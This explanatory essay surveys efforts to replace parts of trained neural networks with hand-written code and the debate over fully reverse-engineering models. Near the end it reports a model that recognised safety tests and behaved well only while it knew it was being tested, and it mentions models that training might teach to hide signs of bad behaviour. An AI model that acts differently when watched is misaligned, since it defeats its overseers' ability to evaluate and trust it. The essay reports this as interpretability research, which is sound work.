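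The researchers then gave seven other language models 30 instances, three from each of ten tasks, choosing those on which Astra had done worst. Astra had passed 13 of the 30. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29. Fifteen of the instances depended on unseen photographs, and the successor passed 14 of these, while the older model had passed one. Claude Fable 5.2 passed about three quarters of the 30 instances, and none of the three open-weight models passed more than a fifth.

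Part of the gain arises because the researchers chose instances that Astra had failed, so its score on them understates its usual ability. Astra had passed 59 per cent of all the scored instances of the same ten tasks. A rise from 59 to 97 per cent would still be large for one model's successor. However, the learned networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000 parameters, so even the newer model's result is no evidence that it could read the weights of a large language model.

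## Hand-written replacements for parts of large trained networks

Someone who fully understood part of a trained network could delete that part's weights and write new ones. Researchers tried this on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the car-detecting neuron, years before language models could write networks. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that imitates part of InceptionV1. It fills in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with neurons that detect curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

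### Curve detectors written by hand

InceptionV1 has a family of ten neurons that respond to curves at different orientations. Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter* describes how the network builds them from Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. The next layers combine these filters into detectors for lines and simple curves, and a later layer combines those into the full curve detectors. At each step, a neuron has positive weights from the detectors whose angle matches that part of its own line or curve.

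A toy version with three positions shows why this works. An arch slopes up on the left, is flat in the middle and slopes down on the right. Suppose a curve neuron has, at each position, weight 1 from the line detector that matches the arch and −1 from the others. An arch then gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A flat line matches only in the middle, so it gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

Rotating the whole pattern of weights gives the detector for a curve at another orientation, so a program needs to state the rule only once. Shah estimates that such repetition reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 1,000 to explain.

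According to Shah, one of the researchers chose the new weights without looking at the original ones. The team then showed both networks artificial curves, and the hand-written neurons responded much as the trained ones did over a range of radii and orientations. But they did not handle colours and textures as well, so some of the trained weights must compute something that the hand-written program leaves out. Artificial curves are also an easier test than putting the hand-written neurons into the classifier and measuring its accuracy on photographs.

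InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, so the program covered less than a tenth of them. Olah said in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. He also showed that researchers who understand a neuron can predict the effect of removing it. When the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. But he added that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network completely, and he challenged the field to do so for just one.

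### A language model with few connections

Curves suit this method because a rotated curve is still a curve. Shah wondered what the equivalent symmetry would be in language. Gao and colleagues took a different approach and trained language models to have fewer connections to explain.

Gao and colleagues trained models to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually raised the share of zeros until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. During each search, they fixed every neuron or channel outside the circuit at its average value, so it carried no information about the particular input.

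One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needs only nine connections:

1. One neuron in an early MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in the same layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

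In RASP this would be one "select" and one "aggregate", so a person could easily write these weights from the description. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It seems to count opening brackets, but it actually averages a bracket detector over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. With made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the method works as follows:

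| List | Tokens so far | Opening brackets | Average | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | one |
| Nested | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | two |
| Nested but longer | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | one (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would make the model fail, and they did. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. The successful prediction is good evidence that the explanation is right, because the researchers had not used this error to find the circuit. A hand-written replacement could easily lose the error, since a programmer told that the circuit "counts brackets" would write a counter, which would work better than the original but would not reproduce its behaviour.

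These circuits are a small part of the models. Gao and colleagues chose three because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 such connections, and the researchers left out less important components with another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already having examples of the task.

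The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The dense model therefore has a related signal, but this experiment does not show how its weights compute it.

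A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model, so whether single weights can be explained seems to depend on how the model was trained.

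### Addition by many partial rules

A language model may not contain a short program for a task even when one exists. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found that ordinary language models get most of their accuracy on arithmetic from many neurons that each apply a rough rule, a combination the researchers call a "bag of heuristics". They found no single procedure, such as a chain of full adders.

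Rough rules can produce an exact answer if enough of them support the same one. Suppose that for 47 + 38 one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 80 to 89, and another raises the scores of all answers ending in 5. Then both neurons raise the score of 85, while only the first raises the score of 82 and only the second raises the score of 75.

The real rules are less tidy. Nikankin and colleagues examined a neuron in layer 30 that most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05". They classified it under two rules, one for results that match a digit pattern and one for results from 4 to 6, but the ten numbers it promotes most also include 948 and 891, which fit neither.

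Replacing all these neurons with a hand-written adder would probably make the model better at arithmetic, but the adder would not be a translation of the old weights. A faithful rewrite would have to list the rules, how strongly each one counts, and the cases where they combine to give a wrong answer.

### A patch of 131,072 weights

A small edit can greatly change a model's behaviour even without such a list. In the best-known experiment by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra tried to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on 50 practice inputs, but could not train it.

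Maier recounts that Astra noticed the model often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the loops to one direction in the residual stream (a particular combination of its numbers) that the MLPs in two layers were writing. Astra then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, 0.016 per cent of the model.

As a two-dimensional example of such a subtraction, suppose that a hidden unit writes (2, 1) to the residual stream and the harmful direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of the unit's output along that direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along the direction is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The unit can still write other information, but it no longer contributes to the loop.

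| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33% |

The last row explains most of the gain. Before the edit, the model finished only about 7 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, so its score could hardly have been higher. The edit let the model use mathematical ability it already had. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same procedure on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, its score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

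An engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited Qwen model and reran its evaluation, so the improvement is well documented. It is less clear how reliably Astra can find such an edit. Astra made one attempt for each allowance of practice runs, and with 25 runs instead of 50 the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1 per cent. Maier also points out that nobody compared the edit with simpler remedies, such as changing how the model samples its next token. Qwen's makers already warn that these sampling settings can cause loops.

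To make this patch, Astra had to find what was causing the loops but did not need to know how the model solves an equation, because the other 99.984 per cent of the weights still did that. A programmer can similarly disable a faulty instruction in a binary without recovering the program's source code.

### Patches that add an ability

Patches can also add new behavior if the network already performs most of the computation it requires. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a trained network's weights and compute changes to them. One network translated commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. During training it had seen "jump" only on its own, and it got every longer command containing "jump" wrong.

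Claude's program replaced the numbers that represent "jump" with the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added output weights for the jumping action. These changes to 257 weights raised accuracy on the longer commands from 0 to 99.8 per cent. Training on commands generated from the grammar reached 99.6 per cent but changed 152,718 weights, about 594 times as many. The patch could be so small because the network could already combine other verbs with "twice", so Claude only had to make the representation of "jump" similar to those of these verbs.

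For an image classifier, Claude wrote a program that looks for hidden units that do almost nothing on clear pictures. The program turns a few of these units into detectors for visual noise, which subtract the effect of the noise when they switch on. Li and colleagues ran ten such programs on five other networks with the same architecture but different initial weights. The programs kept 83 to 110 per cent of their original benefit on average. Copying the changed numbers into the other networks gave almost no benefit, because a unit that does almost nothing in one network may be important in another.

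The program that makes the patch is therefore more like source code than the patch is. It describes what to look for and what to change, and someone can run it again on a new network, much as a programmer recompiles source code for a new processor. But it describes only the change and doesn't explain what the rest of the network does.

### A model that is 97 per cent tables

A program fills 97 per cent of the stored bytes in Kim's language model without training, the largest written share of any language model. The language model Gemini 4 Neon designed the program, which counts patterns in 31.8 billion tokens of text and stores the results in 7.96 gibibytes of tables.

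Some tables list the tokens that most often follow the last one to five tokens. If "pepper" followed "salt and" in 60 of 100 cases, for example, the entry for "salt and" would give "pepper" a high score. Other tables allow gaps between words, group synonyms or record which concepts occur together. A transformer with 103 million trained weights uses the tables and learns how much to rely on each one at each position.

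To see how much the tables help, Kim trained the same transformer without them and compared the two models' *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The tables lowered perplexity from 52.1 to 46.4. Kim estimates that making the trained network 1.5 times larger would have had a similar effect. That would add about 50 million weights, which take up at most 0.2 gigabytes, so learned weights use space far more efficiently than these tables do.

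We can therefore infer little from the 97 per cent figure about how much of a language model anyone can write by hand. Gradient descent still produced the part that combines the evidence, and that part is no easier to read than in other models.

Adding facts to the finished model required another part. Writing them into the tables failed because the few tokens just before an answer, such as "... was born in", are usually the same for many questions. Kim stores each new fact as a separate record, which takes effect only when its subject appears in the recent text and the model's internal state matches the one stored with the fact. After 10,000 additions, the model answered 99.9 per cent of the new questions correctly. With ordinary further training, it recalled at most 36.3 per cent of the facts, and its perplexity rose above 1,000. The records are the most code-like part of the system because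 people and language models can read, correct or delete them, but they are in a database attached to the network, not in its weights.

### How much information a model can hold

The size of a full rewrite depends partly on how much a model has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. If each token is one of 2,048 possibilities, specifying it takes 11 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, specifying it takes only one more bit, so the model must store the other ten. Morris and colleagues added up these savings and used larger and larger sets of strings until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

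At that rate, a model with eight billion weights could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is as much as 3,600 books of a million characters each. The training text of one well-known model of that size takes up around seven terabytes, about two thousand times as much, so the model cannot have memorized most of it.

Other experiments give lower figures:

| Source | What the models memorized | Bits per weight | Total for eight billion weights |
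|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Artificial facts | 2 | 2 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 GB |

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that the two-bit figure required about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that it fell to 0.7 bits when each weight was stored in only four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a different family of transformers. Morris and colleagues list capacities for models of up to about seven million weights, so the 3.6-gigabyte figure also depends on the same rate holding in a model more than 1,000 times larger.

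Capacity is the most that training can store in a network of a given size. The shortest program that does what a particular network does may be much shorter than that, or longer. The hand-written network for the parity of 50 bits has 2,601 weights, which could hold over 9,000 bits at 3.6 bits each, yet a one-line formula describes it completely. A program that exactly reproduced every output of a language model with eight billion weights might have to be longer than the model's capacity of 3.6 gigabytes, because small irregularities in the weights also affect the outputs. The only firm upper limit on the program's length is the size of the weights file plus a short program to run it, or about 16 gigabytes if each weight has 16 bits.

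Nobody can simply calculate where the true length lies between these extremes. The length of the shortest program that produces a given string is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, and no algorithm can compute it for every string. Morris and colleagues used Kolmogorov complexity to define memorization but had to estimate it from the models' predictions. The shortest program might also be hard to read, because programmers often make code clearer by making it longer.

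### What stands in the way of a full rewrite

Writing a replacement requires a specification of what it should do. A curve detector can be specified in a sentence, but no specification exists for most of what a large model does. Shah gives the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes even the part of the city, but its researchers found no neuron for San Francisco and no sign that it combines "California" with "city", so they had no rule to write down. The digit classifiers that Astra wrote without seeing any images had the same problem on a smaller scale.

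Much of a language model's content also consists of facts, which no rule can generate. Knowing a thousand people's birthplaces, for example, does not help predict another person's. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with seven billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights. A rewritten model could keep its facts in a database, as Kim's does. But a faithful one would need the original model's facts, including the false ones and those it recalls only when a question is worded a certain way. Someone would have to extract them all.

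Superposition makes it hard to rewrite one part at a time, because new weights for one feature can damage others. Weight-sparse training reduces the overlap between features but does not remove it. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits for more complex tasks still spread some concepts over several nodes that also had other functions.

Even a good explanation of one part of a network leaves some error, and the errors accumulate as more parts are replaced. If a model had 100 parts, each replacement worked 99 per cent of the time and any failure spoiled the answer, the rewritten model would be right only 37 per cent of the time. Real errors partly cancel, but the compact proofs for small networks show how hard it is to guarantee that they will. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Neel Nanda's team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. It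 reports that the leading method for separating overlapping features still has a significant error that "shows no signs of going away".

*Self-repair* also makes the errors hard to measure. When researchers disable one part of a model, later parts often compensate, so the output may barely change even if the disabled part was important. A poor replacement could pass a test for the same reason.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

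Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, thinks complete understanding is still worth pursuing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. He expects this difference to matter most when two explanations of a model predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model may be hiding its aims. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will work on future models, which may be very different.

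Gao points to progress since 2022, when a well-known study explained a simple language task with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each but did not explain the MLPs. His team explained tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favors the newer work, as he partly concedes, because his team trained models to be easy to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers had to work with an existing one. His next goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He hopes its recurring patterns would help people understand larger models.

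Nanda once shared this ambition, but Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". Nanda's team at Google DeepMind says it has been disappointed by progress towards full reverse engineering, and recommends choosing practical problems and trying the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in the tests, partly because it recognized that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They learned something important about the model without understanding most of it, much as Astra repaired Qwen without knowing how Qwen does algebra.

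A reply to Gao's post argues that full human understanding is impossible in principle, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question does not solve this, because a complete answer must also rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. Another reply defends Gao's aim by arguing that practical methods are limited. If developers rely on a simple signal of bad behaviour, training may teach models to hide the signal, and only a deeper understanding would reveal this.

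The evidence supports Nanda's view of what is possible now. The written curve detectors, the nine connections for quotation marks and the patch to Qwen each cover a tiny part of a network. Gao and colleagues say that their method cannot fully interpret the most advanced models, and that such models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Gao's case rests on what further research could achieve. Language models can already decompile small networks in minutes, so a day's work per circuit need not remain an obstacle. But faster work does not remove the other obstacles, since no person could read an explanation several gigabytes long, even if an AI system produced it quickly and it was correct.
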